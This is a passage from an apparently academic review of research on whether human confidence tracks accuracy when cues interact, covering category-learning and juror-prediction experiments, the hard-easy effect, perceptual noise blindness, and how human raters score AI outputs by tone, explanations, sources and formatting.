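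Students who never learned a rule are better evidence of whether people notice that they have missed a combination. Of the 44 students in the thesis, 39 mastered the exclusive-or rule but only 25 mastered the rule with exceptions. Over the last five blocks of that task, the 19 who failed were about as confident as the 25 who succeeded, although they were much less accurate in the final two blocks. They had seen the right answer after every verdict for 20 blocks. With groups this small, a modest difference in confidence could have gone undetected, but this is still some of the most direct support for the premise that confidence does not reflect a missed combination.

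### Confidence after the rule is learned

Students' confidence lagged behind their accuracy after they learned the harder rules. According to the thesis, students who mastered the exclusive-or rule went from 78% right in one block to 100% in the next two, while their confidence rose more gradually. Those who mastered the rule with exceptions went from 81% to 100%, but their confidence rose only in the final block, after a whole block of feedback had confirmed their answers.

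Žauhar and colleagues describe these students as cautious. The evidence of a lag is less consistent for the exclusive-or rule. Confidence rose in a straight line when the researchers included all students, but showed a bend closer to the jump in accuracy when they included only those who had learned all three rules.

The same students could thus be overconfident while searching for a rule and underconfident just after finding it. Their caution seems reasonable, because they rated each verdict before seeing the right answer and could not know that they would get the whole block right. The researchers chose the final two blocks because the students made no errors in them, so any rating below 100% there counts as underconfidence.

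### Rating the rule instead of the verdict

In a second experiment, 35 other students learned the same three rules. Instead of rating each verdict, they rated how close they felt to finding the rule after each block, from 1 (not close at all) to 7 (completely confident). These ratings followed accuracy more closely than the confidence ratings had.

| Rule | Correlation of accuracy with confidence in each verdict | Correlation of accuracy with felt closeness to the rule |
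|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Exclusive-or | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Rule with exceptions | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The difference between the two kinds of rating was statistically significant for both interacting rules, but not for the one-feature rule. Among the correlations with confidence, only the one of 0.41 differed reliably from zero.

These correlations compare students with each other, so the 0.41 means that students who were right more often tended to be more confident. It does not show whether a given student was more confident in right verdicts than in wrong ones. The correlations also cover only the last five blocks. Over the whole session, Žauhar found correlations between confidence and accuracy of 0.58, 0.77 and 0.55, but the filled-in blocks inflate these because they count every fast learner as 100% accurate and 100% confident.

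Students may have judged their closeness to the rule more accurately than their verdicts because they had more information. They rated their closeness to the rule after seeing the right answers for all eight figures, so they could have based the rating on how many they had just got wrong. They rated their confidence in each verdict before getting any feedback on it. The researchers favour this kind of explanation. The students whom Gigerenzer and colleagues tested also judged their total score more accurately than their individual answers.

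In the second experiment, students also wrote down the rule after each block. Žauhar scored each description by how many of the eight figures it would classify correctly. Students who mastered the exclusive-or rule were already describing it perfectly at the end of the last block in which they made errors. Students with better descriptions also rated themselves closer to the rule, with correlations of 0.93 for the exclusive-or rule and 0.82 for the rule with exceptions. So people who learned these combinations could generally put them into words, and their ratings reflected this. A doctor who has learned a combination from years of cases without ever stating it might have less insight.

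### An additive rule of equal difficulty

The experiment has limits. The participants were psychology students at one university, and they saw the same eight figures up to 20 times, often enough to memorize them. Unlike in most professional judgments, the feedback was never wrong, and a student who found the rule could be certain of every answer.

A more serious limit is that the study included no additive rule that uses several features. The one-feature rule has no interaction, but it also differs from the others in difficulty and in how many features matter. Shepard's set includes an additive rule, type IV, under which a figure belongs to A if it has at least two of three features, such as being black, triangular and small. A student could apply it by giving each feature one point and requiring two points. Žauhar and colleagues left it out because earlier work had found it about as hard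 as the rule with exceptions, but that similarity would make it a good comparison.

Few experiments since 2016 have come closer to testing how confidence tracks accuracy in these tasks. Smith, Jackson and colleagues compared two closely matched exclusive-or tasks, one of which had a rule that was easy to put into words. People learned the task with the easily stated rule suddenly, by discovering the rule. But the experiment was about how people learn such rules, and its main findings do not concern confidence.

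Asking for ratings may also change what people learn. Double, Tran and Goldwater (2025), in *Judgments of learning impair rule-based discovery*, found that people were worse at discovering a rule when they had to judge their own learning along the way. Every student in the Rijeka experiments gave ratings of some kind, so there is no way to tell how well they would have learned the rules without giving ratings. A future test could include a group that gives none.

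### Integrating two dimensions

Some research on category learning mostly uses additive rules, although it seems to be about combinations. Psychologists distinguish rule-based tasks, where people can easily put the best strategy into words, from information-integration tasks, where they cannot. Suppose people must decide whether lines that vary in length and steepness belong to category A. In a rule-based task, a line might belong to A if it is both long enough and steep enough. In an information-integration task, it might belong to A if its length and steepness add up to more than some threshold.

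The names are misleading here, because the cues interact in the rule-based version but not in the integration version. Under the rule-based version, length makes no difference unless the line is steep enough. An extra unit of length in the integration version always adds the same amount, however steep the line is. *Social incentives improve deliberative but not procedural learning in older adults*, for example, uses an integration task in which each of three relevant features counts as +1 or −1, and a figure belongs to A if the total is above zero. This is the same two-out-of-three rule as Shepard's type IV.

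Paul, Boomer and colleagues (2010), in *Information–integration category learning and the human uncertainty response*, gave people the option of answering "uncertain" in integration tasks, where the right answer depends on a combination of cues. After standard training, people used the option similarly in rule-based and integration tasks. When they had the option from the start, many failed to master the integration task. In a third experiment, the researchers traced this failure to how people used the option. They explain that it let people set aside the figures that did not fit a simple rule they could state.

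This result is only indirect evidence about interacting cues, but it counts against the premise that people fail to notice what their rule leaves out. These participants kept the simple rule, but they apparently recognized the exceptions and expressed doubt about them. People who miss an interaction could do the same if the exceptions were frequent and feedback exposed them, as it did here.

Across four experiments in Schoenherr's *Dissociating Implicit and Explicit Category Learning Systems using Confidence Reports*, people were clearly overconfident about rule-based categories but only marginally so about integration categories. This does not by itself show that interacting cues produce more overconfidence than additive ones, because a rule-based category can depend on a single feature, so the comparison may not involve an interaction. Schoenherr concludes that confidence is tied more closely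 to knowledge that people can state.

### Knowing which cues one uses

People can hardly adjust their confidence for neglecting a cue if they do not know that they neglect it. Researchers have studied this self-knowledge by training people to predict a criterion from several cues, with feedback that is sometimes wrong. They then compare how much each person used a cue, measured by its regression weight, with that person's own rating of its relevance. The two often agree only moderately, among experts as well as students. In more complex tasks, people may learn little that they can put into words about the cues, yet their beliefs about the cues may still influence their verdicts and make them worse.

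*Implicit and explicit processes in multiple cue judgement*, a 2009 University of Plymouth thesis, reports eight experiments of this general kind. In them, people who had more explicit knowledge of the cues also made better judgments. Conscious thought played a part in learning negative cues, where a higher cue value means a lower criterion value, but not in learning positive ones. People may therefore also need conscious thought to learn a cue that is positive in some cases and negative in others, but the experiments did not test this.

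These methods also don't measure awareness of interactions. The regressions usually give each cue a single weight, and a relevance rating can't show that a cue matters only when another is present. In the flu example, a doctor who understood cue 2 perfectly might not know how to rate it, since it matters only in combination with cue 1.

### Judging jurors, with an equation to hand

Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, used real cases in which the cues did interact, according to the equation fitted to them. Participants played a lawyer predicting whether prospective jurors thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end their own life. The "jurors" were respondents to the 1993 General Social Survey, a national survey in the United States. For each one, participants saw five cues, gave a verdict and stated their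 confidence from 50% to 100%.

The researchers fitted an equation to 286 of these people:

log odds of yes = 0.31 − 0.02A − 0.26P − 0.37C + 0.21R + 0.63S + 0.30PC − 0.27CR

Here A is age, P is party (from 0 for a strong Democrat to 6 for a strong Republican), C is alcohol use (1 for drinkers and 2 for abstainers), R is attendance at religious services (from 0 for never to 8 for several times a week), and S is acceptance of sex before marriage (from 1 to 4). The last two terms are interactions. Each step up in religious attendance changes the log odds by 0.21 − 0.27 = −0.06 for a drinker and by 0.21 − 0.54 = −0.33 for an abstainer.

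For a 40-year-old independent who drinks and rates premarital sex a 3, the equation gives a 76% chance of a yes with no religious attendance and 66% with the most frequent attendance. If this person doesn't drink, the chance falls from 84% to 28% over the same range of attendance. Someone who gave attendance the same weight for every juror would overweight it for drinkers or underweight it for nondrinkers.

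The equation correctly classified 77% of the people used to build it and 74% of new people. Using only the best single cue, acceptance of premarital sex, correctly classified 70% of the new people. The interactions therefore probably added little to accuracy, although Sieck and Arkes did not report how well the equation would have done without them. They also did not test whether participants noticed the interactions. The experiment shows how confident people were in a task with interacting cues, but not whether the interactions made them overconfident.

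In the first experiment, 114 students judged 120 jurors and then another 60 as a test. Without the equation or any feedback, they were right 61% of the time and stated 76% confidence. They would have done better by following the best single cue. Their confidence was only about three points higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones, so they had little idea which jurors they were misjudging.

Other students could see the equation's prediction for any juror by clicking a button, and they knew that it had been right 77% of the time. They clicked for only 30% to 43% of the test jurors. Afterwards they estimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. Those who had received feedback estimated 49% on average and those who had not estimated 61%, but both groups had been right in only about a quarter of those cases.

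### Which feedback reduced overconfidence

Sieck and Arkes tried several kinds of feedback over three experiments. Participants always received the feedback before the test, and the table shows their overconfidence on the test.

| Feedback | Overconfidence without it | Overconfidence with it |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer after each juror, no equation | 15 points | 13 points |
| The right answer after each juror, equation available | 12 points | 11 points |
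| Prompts to reflect on cases where they disagreed with the equation | 7 points | 8 points |
| A graph of their own average confidence and accuracy | 7 points | 6 points |
| A similar graph, with questions to answer from memory | 10 points | 6 points |

Only the last kind made a reliable difference. Participants saw a graph of their results and then had to enter their average confidence, their accuracy and how much they should adjust their confidence to match. The researchers thought people could too easily ignore or forget a graph they had only looked at.

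In that experiment, overconfidence fell because accuracy rose. Participants who had answered the questions consulted the equation for 68% of the jurors, compared with 48% in the control group. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 64% for the control group, while mean confidence was 74% in both groups. In a separate check without the equation, the same feedback lowered confidence from 75% to 71% but barely changed accuracy, which was 56% without feedback and 58% with it. Participants who received the feedback were still overconfident by about 13 points.

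The feedback did not improve resolution in the main experiment. Confidence was about five points higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones, with or without it. A graph of averages can show people that they are too sure overall, but it does not show them that religious attendance matters more for jurors who don't drink.

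## Whether difficulty alone explains the overconfidence

The overconfidence that Žauhar and colleagues found with interacting rules may be due only to how hard those rules are. Settling this requires estimating how much overconfidence difficulty produces by itself, then comparing equally hard tasks.

### The hard-easy effect

The hard-easy effect is clear on questions with two possible answers, where people tend to be overconfident when they get fewer than about 75% right and underconfident when they get more right. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, pooled results from 130 groups of people who had answered general-knowledge questions and stated their confidence from 50% to 100%. For 95 of the groups, researchers had picked the questions themselves or did not say where they came from. For the other 35, researchers had drawn the questions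 at random from a defined set, such as all the countries in the world.

In both sets of results, people were overconfident when accuracy was low and underconfident when it was high. For questions that researchers had picked, the fitted line runs from 20 points of overconfidence at 50% accuracy to 17 points of underconfidence at 100%. For randomly chosen questions, it runs from 12 points of overconfidence to 14 points of underconfidence.

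These lines give a rough yardstick for the experiments with interacting cues. Under the two interacting rules, Žauhar's students were right in 66% to 69% of the verdicts they gave and were overconfident by 8 points. At that accuracy, the lines predict overconfidence of 6 to 8 points for picked questions and 2 to 4 for random ones. Sieck and Arkes's students, who judged jurors, were right 61% of the time and overconfident by 15 points, while the lines predict 12 points for picked questions and 6 for random ones. Individual studies scatter around the lines by 3 or 4 points, so neither result clearly exceeds the overconfidence people show on ordinary quiz questions of the same difficulty.

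### How much of the effect is statistical

Random error in people's ratings can produce the hard-easy effect without any bias. Suppose a judge answers 100 hard questions, guessing on 60 of them and having a 70% chance of being right on each of the other 40. The judge knows which are which but reports confidence imprecisely. Half the reports are exact, a quarter are 20 points too high and a quarter are 20 points too low. This error has a variance of 0.02, the value Juslin and colleagues estimated from their own experiments. The scale starts at 50%, so the judge says 50% whenever the error would take the report lower.

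| Stated confidence | Number of verdicts | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | 54% |
| 70% | 35 | 61% |
| 90% | 10 | 70% |

The judge seems overconfident by 20 points when stating 90%, because each of those verdicts had a 70% chance of being right and an error raised the stated confidence. This is regression to the mean. High reports are high partly by chance, so the accuracy of those verdicts is less extreme than the reports.

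The judge's average confidence is also too high, at 61% compared with 58% accuracy, because errors in judging confidence on the guesses can only raise it. On an easy test with 60 certain answers and 40 that have an 80% chance of being right, errors on the certain answers can only lower confidence. Mean confidence would then be 89% and accuracy 92%, so the same judge would look underconfident.

In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) used random error to reconcile research finding that people are underconfident with research finding that they are overconfident.

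Luck in the scores has a similar effect. A judge who has a 75% chance of being right on every question, and always reports 75% confidence, might get 17 of 20 questions right on one test and 13 of 20 on another. The judge then looks underconfident by 10 points on the "easy" test and overconfident by 10 points on the "hard" one, although the tests were equally difficult.

Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derives the exact condition for the effect. Across a series of tests, overconfidence falls as accuracy rises if and only if

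r × (standard deviation of mean confidence) < standard deviation of accuracy

where r is the correlation between mean confidence and accuracy. A judge who gives random ratings has an r of zero and therefore shows the effect. A judge who is perfectly calibrated on every question also shows it, because luck makes the scores vary more than the confidence. Merkle concludes that the effect disappears only on tests where people are nearly certain of every answer, and that its presence cannot support one theory of confidence over another.

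The choice of questions matters too. In the pooled results, mean confidence was 73% both for questions picked by experimenters and for questions drawn at random, but people got 64% of the picked questions right and 72% of the random ones. They were overconfident by 9 points on the picked questions and by 1 point on the random ones. Like Gigerenzer and colleagues, Juslin and colleagues attribute the difference to trick questions. Cases in which one cue reverses another mislead people in the same way, and the experimenter decides how many to include.

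Juslin and colleagues then took their own results from random questions and corrected them for luck and for the ends of the scale. Before the corrections, overconfidence rose by about 6 points for each 10-point drop in accuracy. After them, it rose by 2 points, which was no longer reliably different from zero.

### Whether a real bias remains

Griffin and Tversky objected that random questions remove overconfidence only because they are easier. They asked people about American states on three topics, without picking tricky questions, and still found overconfidence. Accuracy on the three topics was 68%, 51% and 49%. The psychologist Gideon Keren wrote in 1997 that overconfidence had appeared in enough studies with randomly sampled questions to rule out a purely statistical explanation.

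Juslin and colleagues reply that ratings on hard questions will look overconfident for reasons that have nothing to do with how people think. They would accept a bias as proven if it also appeared on easier questions, but they found no study using random questions that showed significant overconfidence when accuracy was above 75%. This is a demanding standard, since a real bias might affect only hard questions. Their own comparison of equally hard questions does not rule out a bias. At 65% accuracy, people were overconfident by 10 points on picked questions and by 5 points on random ones. By their estimates, errors at the ends of the scale would produce about 3 of those 5 points, and the other 2 are within the margin of error.

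A model of random error can also fit the data when the errors are not random. Merkle points out that such a model can reproduce the judgments of people who neglect the alternative answer, so the estimated error probably includes some systematic bias. Harvey (1997) objects that those who explain overconfidence as regression seem to use the word for something quite different from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. Moore and Healy (2008) distinguished three kinds of overconfidence and found that overprecision, excessive certainty that one's beliefs are correct, is more persistent than overrating one's performance or one's rank among others.

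A verdict given with 90% confidence but a 70% chance of being right is equally risky whether the excess confidence comes from bias or from noise, so the cause may not matter much to someone relying on the judge. It does matter for deciding whether interaction between cues adds to overconfidence. If accuracy is the same in two conditions, noise, luck and the ends of the confidence scale affect both about equally, so a difference in confidence between them needs another explanation.

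### Overconfidence when the items disagree

In *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019) compared conditions of similar accuracy in six experiments with 128 people. Eight striped patches appeared in a ring for 150 milliseconds, and participants decided whether the average tilt was clockwise or counterclockwise from horizontal. After each answer, they learned whether they were right.

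The researchers made the task harder in two ways. Lowering the contrast added encoding noise, which is error in seeing each patch. Varying the tilts from patch to patch added integration noise, which is error in combining the patches. The main comparison was between faint patches with identical tilts and clear patches whose tilts had a standard deviation of 10 degrees.

Each change reduced accuracy by about 12% compared with clear patches that all had the same tilt. Among the 40 people in the first two experiments, accuracy did not differ reliably between the two harder conditions (p > 0.7). The other test results suggest that the gap was probably under one point and unlikely to exceed about three, though this does not prove that accuracy was equal. The researchers used the same levels of contrast and variability for everyone, so accuracy in the two conditions matched on average but not necessarily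 for each person.

Twenty participants stated their confidence from 50% to 100%, under a scoring rule that rewarded honest probabilities. They were more confident when clear patches disagreed than when faint patches agreed. They were overconfident with disagreeing patches, and significantly more so than with faint ones. Because this last test compares overconfidence rather than confidence, it accounts for any small difference in accuracy.

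Disagreement lowered confidence slightly compared with clear patches that agreed, but only because people answered more slowly and were less confident in slow answers. Once the researchers accounted for response time, disagreement had no effect on confidence. So people noticed some effect of the difficulty, as critics of the argument's third premise might expect, but their confidence didn't fall enough to match their accuracy.

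The other experiments tested the result in different ways.

- **Opting out.** Participants could skip a judgment and take a 75% chance of being marked correct. They skipped less often when clear patches disagreed than when the patches were faint, although they were about equally accurate.
- **Using a hint.** A cue before the patches appeared sometimes gave the right answer with 75% probability. People relied on it more when the patches were faint, as they should have, but less when the patches disagreed.
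- **Noticing the disagreement.** When asked whether the tilts varied a lot or a little, people were right 76% of the time. Even on those trials, they relied on the hint less than they did with faint patches.
- **Keeping conditions constant.** Holding the amount of disagreement fixed for a whole block of trials did not make people rely on the hint more than they did with clear patches that agreed.
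- **Fewer patches.** People were no more accurate with four patches than with eight, which suggests that their errors did not come from looking at only some of the patches.

Herce Castañón and colleagues conclude that people are blind to their own integration noise. A simplified example shows how this would cause overconfidence. Suppose clockwise arrays give an average impression of 1 and counterclockwise arrays an average of −1, and that encoding noise and integration noise each have a variance of 1. A person has an impression of exactly 1. The chance that the array is clockwise is

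1 / (1 + e^(−2 × impression / variance))

With the true variance of 2, the answer is 73%. Someone who counts only the encoding noise uses a variance of 1 and gets 88%.

A model with this blindness fitted people's answers better than one in which people correctly allow for both kinds of noise. It also fitted better than one in which people allow for integration noise but cannot tell which arrays produce most of it.

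### The rival explanation from neural networks

Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, trained image-recognition networks on the same kind of task. These networks derive both the verdict and the confidence from a single output and contain no model of their own noise. When the researchers raised contrast and variability together, keeping accuracy at about 70%, the networks became more confident, as people do.

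The researchers traced this to the networks' outputs. With higher contrast and variability, the outputs for clockwise and counterclockwise arrays moved further apart and became more spread out. Suppose the average outputs are 1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the change doubles both the averages and the standard deviation. The network is right 84% of the time before and after. But if outputs above 2 or below −2 count as high confidence, the share of high-confidence verdicts rises from 16% to 52%.

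This explanation depends on raising both variability and contrast. When the researchers raised variability alone, the outputs spread out more but the two categories moved closer together. The greater separation came from raising contrast. The explanation can still apply to the main comparison by Herce Castañón and colleagues, because their disagreeing patches also had four times the contrast of the faint ones.

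The networks produced this result without explicitly misjudging their own noise, so such a misjudgment isn't necessary for it, but people may not produce it in the same way. When the task was to judge the average colour of eight patches, the networks again became more confident as strength and variability rose, whereas people in an earlier experiment became less confident.

The two explanations are also closer than they first appear, because in both, confidence does not fully reflect the noise. Shekhar and Rahnev grant that overconfidence arises in their account because the standard for high confidence stays fixed while uncertainty changes, which might itself be called blindness. They disagree with Herce Castañón and colleagues mainly about whether the extra noise comes from the stimulus or from the person's own reasoning.

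Rahnev calls this variance neglect and considers it the most promising explanation for most cases in which confidence and accuracy diverge. The neglect can be partial. People do adjust for large differences in noise, but not by enough.

### Clear cases that are hard to classify

Rahnev found well over 50 studies from the past 15 years in which confidence and accuracy did not change together in perceptual tasks. In by far the largest group, experimenters raised the overall strength of the stimulus without favouring either answer, most commonly by making it both stronger and more variable. This usually produced higher confidence at the same accuracy, but in several experiments with arrays of colours, and one with moving dots, confidence was lower. So disagreement among items does not always make people overconfident, even in simple visual tasks.

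*Stimulus reliability but not boundary distance manipulations violate the folded-X pattern* (Xue, Fung and Rahnev, 2026) separated two sources of difficulty. People judged whether a striped patch tilted left or right of a 45-degree line. The task varied the patch's contrast, which changed how visible it was, and how far it tilted from the line. The table gives the change from the hardest level to the easiest for the 55 people in the main analysis.

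| Change | Increase in d′ | Increase in confidence (4-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher contrast | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Larger tilt from the line | 1.23 | 0.23 |

People did better on faint patches with a large tilt than on clear patches with a small tilt, but they were less confident about the faint ones. A second experiment with moving dots gave similar results. *Similarities and differences in the effects of different stimulus manipulations* (Fung, Shekhar and colleagues, 2025) compared tilt with other features, such as patch size and image noise. Only tilt affected accuracy more than confidence.

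Neural networks reproduced this difference between contrast and tilt, but not people's confidence in their errors. When contrast was high, people were more confident in their wrong answers, while the networks were less confident in theirs. Xue and colleagues take this as a sign that human confidence involves something ordinary networks lack, perhaps a sense of how easy a case looks.

If people do judge difficulty partly by how clear a case looks, interacting cues could reduce accuracy more than confidence. A doctor can see two symptoms clearly and still not know that one changes the meaning of the other, so nothing about the case looks difficult. But the same could happen with an additive rule that has awkward weights, because its cues would look just as clear.

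### Averaging is an additive task

None of these experiments required people to use interacting cues to reach a verdict. People judged the average tilt of eight patches, and a patch tilted 5 degrees clockwise adds the same amount to that average whether or not the others agree with it. Herce Castañón and colleagues showed that people overlook the accuracy they lose when combining items that disagree, which is different from overlooking an interaction.

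Integration noise makes a person's answers vary when the same case comes up again, whereas a missed interaction can produce the same wrong answer every time. The doctor in the flu example who ignores cue 2 may apply cue 1 flawlessly and have no integration noise. Someone else can know an interacting rule perfectly and still underestimate how often they slip when applying it.

The right verdict in these experiments depends only on the average tilt, but the tilt and the noise interact in determining the right confidence. Likewise, in the earlier experiment with dice, the number of dice changed how much confidence a given lead justified. The results therefore add to the evidence that people give too little weight to whatever changes the reliability of their information. They don't show what happens to confidence when one cue changes which verdict is right.

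### A test that would separate the two

A clean test would compare two rules that differ only in whether the cues interact. The flu example can provide both. Under its interacting rule, the probability of flu 1 starts at 0.5, then rises or falls by 0.2 depending on cue 1 and by another 0.2 depending on how the two cues are paired. The additive rule would replace the second adjustment with one of the same size that depends on cue 2 alone.

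| Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Probability of flu 1, additive rule | Probability of flu 1, interacting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First value | First value | 90% | 90% |
| First value | Second value | 50% | 50% |
| Second value | First value | 50% | 10% |
| Second value | Second value | 10% | 50% |

Both rules use two cues. Under either one, a judge who always follows cue 1 is right 70% of the time, and no strategy does better. The ideal confidence is also the same, at 90% in half the cases and 50% in the other half.

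Participants would learn one of the rules from the same number of cases, with the same feedback, and then state the probability that each new verdict is right. If the two groups were equally accurate, but the group with the interacting rule distinguished less between the 90% cases and the 50% cases, difficulty could not explain that difference between the groups.

To test for average overconfidence, the researchers could then stop giving feedback and make nine in ten of the cases 50% cases. As in the earlier flu example, where the mix of cases changed, a participant who kept saying 70% would be overconfident by 16 points under either rule. If interaction itself matters, the group with the interacting rule should be more overconfident than the other group.

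Matching the two groups' accuracy would take some work. Someone who follows cue 2 by mistake is right 70% of the time under the additive rule but only 50% of the time under the interacting one. The students Edgell and colleagues tested also fell well short of 70% on tasks like the interacting one. Researchers could use a pilot study to weaken the additive cues slightly until accuracy matched, then compare each group's confidence with the ideal for its own rule. They should not simply select participants who happened to score the same, because that would tend to pair lucky members of one group with unlucky members of the other and reintroduce regression effects.

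Each participant should learn only one rule. Rahnev describes experiments in which confidence carried over from one trial to the next, even between unrelated tasks. If participants learned both rules, this carryover could hide a real difference between them. In another experiment, mixing two conditions made people's standards for reporting high confidence more similar across the conditions. Confidence then differed greatly between the conditions although accuracy was the same, so mixing the rules could also create a false difference.

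The test would also have to separate a missed interaction from integration noise. Researchers could show each case several times, because noise makes a person's answers vary, while a missed interaction need not. They could also tell some participants the rule at the start, so that any remaining errors would come from applying it. If the extra overconfidence under the interacting rule disappeared in this group, the missed interaction would be the likely cause. If it persisted, blindness to integration noise would be the better explanation.

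## How features of AI outputs combine in raters' scores

The quality of an AI model's output can depend on interacting cues. A mathematical proof with one false step fails, however good the other steps are. Detail improves an answer only if it is accurate, and otherwise makes the answer worse. The effects of other features may simply add up. For example, a spelling mistake probably lowers a recipe's quality by about the same amount whether or not the recipe has headings.

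A firm tone makes an answer better if the claim is right and worse if it is wrong. Suppose one answer states a claim with 95% confidence and another states the same claim with 60%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the firm answer scores 0.00 and the hesitant one 0.16 if the claim is right. If the claim is wrong, they score 0.90 and 0.36. A grader who gives every firm answer the same bonus ignores this reversal.

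Graders usually cannot see whether a claim is right, but they can check whether a source supports it or a calculation works. If they don't, they have little to go on except surface features such as length and tone.

### Scores, comparisons and checklists

A grader may give an output a single score, such as 1 to 5, or compare two outputs and pick the better one. With a checklist, the grader checks criteria one by one, and a formula combines the results. According to *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025), comparisons leave the criteria vague and single scores are hard to define. A checklist makes the criteria explicit, but someone still has to choose the formula, which is often the share of criteria met.

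To analyse comparisons, researchers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model:

log odds that A beats B = quality of A − quality of B

Researchers can model how raters compare two AI outputs by adding up a weighted difference for each feature, such as length. This is a form of policy capturing, and the model is additive unless it also includes terms for combinations of features.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

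In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of 900 outputs, mostly from language models of the time, and another group mark ten kinds of error in them. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, much more than factual errors did. The researchers fitted an additive formula, so they could not tell whether a factual error mattered more in some answers than in others.

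They then used hidden instructions to make models answer assertively or hesitantly, and did their own check of a sample of the answers. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but more in assertive answers and fewer in hesitant ones. Tone therefore affected how they read another cue, the errors, much as the clinical note affected how Norman's radiologists read an X-ray. Ratings of overall quality also correlated 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness.

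Having raters score each criterion separately did not fully prevent one criterion from affecting the score for another. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers rated outputs that answered a different request as less factual as well as less relevant, although they were told to judge facts regardless of the request.

### Experiments that vary several features

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports the most informative experiment on combinations of features. In it, 308 people saw answers to factual questions that few people could answer themselves. Each answer was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Participants rated how well each response justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7.

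| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| Wrong answer | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |

Without sources, an explanation raised the rating almost equally for right answers (2.9 points) and wrong ones (2.7 points). Sources made a larger difference to right answers, adding 1.9 points compared with 1.1 for wrong ones. The links mostly led to accurate information, so anyone who opened them could find where it contradicted a wrong answer, but participants opened links in only about a quarter of the cases that included them.

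Explanations and sources also interacted, as together they raised ratings by less than the sum of their separate effects. The scale's upper limit explains some of this, because adding the two effects would give right answers a rating of 7.4, which is above the maximum. The limit is a less convincing explanation for wrong answers, which would have been rated 6.6 but were actually rated 5.4.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer they were meant to support. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but its figures came to about half. Participants rated these explanations 5.1 on average, compared with 5.6 for consistent ones and 3.4 for wrong answers with no explanation. The contradictory explanations thus scored about half a point lower than consistent ones, whereas a strict grader of proofs would have given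 them no credit. The researchers did not control which explanations contained contradictions, so other differences may have contributed to the gap.

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) varied whether a chatbot's answer was correct and whether an indicator showed high or low confidence in it. The effect of displayed confidence on people's trust depended on correctness, as it should, but this interaction accounted for only about 0.1% of the variance that other effects left unexplained. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) varied detail and confident tone together, but the AI was always right in the fact-checking task, so that task could not show whether people penalised confident errors. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that a warm tone and contextualized answers interacted, even after controlling for length and readability, but it measured persuasion, not ratings of quality.

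Users may prefer a less accurate assistant. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the same model different instructions and tested each version on questions where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. A version told to put accuracy before agreement was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version without special instructions. Yet people who discussed policy questions or emails with the more accurate version found it less respectful and less satisfying. The instructions changed tone, agreement and accuracy together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects or show whether they interacted.

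### Votes between two answers

Real votes offer far more data, but researchers often analyse them in a way that rules out interactions. *MedArena* (2026), for instance, modelled clinicians' votes between answers to medical questions as a weighted sum of length, headings, lists, bold text and citations. The model gave a citation the same weight whether or not it supported the claim. Clinicians may have treated the two cases differently, but the model had no term to capture that difference.

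In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning. They tested every pair of five formatting features for an interaction, found none that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and kept the additive model.

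That test, as they describe it, could hardly have found an interaction. They multiplied the difference between the two answers in one feature by the difference in another. Suppose answer A has bold text and headings and answer B has neither. Both differences are +1, so the product is +1. If the answers swap places, both differences become −1 and the product is still +1. A term that stays the same after the swap says nothing about which answer should win, and its weight should be close to zero whether or not the features interact. A suitable term would multiply the features within each answer first:

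(bold in A × headings in A) − (bold in B × headings in B)

Their tests of how features interact with the setting don't have this problem, because the setting is the same for both answers. Bold text raised the odds of winning by 30% in conversations with a single question and by 7% in longer ones. Code blocks made almost no difference overall, but they were associated with 13% higher odds of winning in programming tasks and 6% lower odds in writing tasks. These opposite effects mostly cancelled out in the average, as also happens when one cue reverses the effect of another. The task results are tentative because the researchers sorted requests by keywords and did not correct for the number of comparisons.

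Zilinskas and colleagues did not measure correctness, so they could not test whether voters reward formatting or length less in wrong answers than in right ones. Their full additive model predicted the winner only 64% of the time, even on the votes used to fit it, so the listed features leave much of the voting unexplained.

Human-written texts provide better evidence that addition suffices. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, predicted votes, prizes and editors' decisions in 42 tasks from long lists of criteria. Letting the criteria interact did not improve the predictions. Similarly, *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) predicted when people want help from AI with 59.7% accuracy using four separate factors, and with 59.5% after adding the six pairwise interactions between them.

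But the criteria in the first of these studies already contained combinations. One criterion for mathematical answers was that every inference is warranted, which an AI judge could assess only by reading the steps together. Adding the resulting score to the others may then work well. A model trained on the full text also predicted preferences better than the criteria did. For votes on short stories, it ranked the preferred story above the less preferred one 79% of the time, compared with 67% for the criteria. Combinations of features missing from the criteria could explain some of the difference.

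*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) argues the opposite, that features with little effect alone, such as politeness, help to predict preferences in combination. Better prediction from adding several features at once is weak evidence that the features interact, because their small separate effects can simply add up.

### Labels that name an expert

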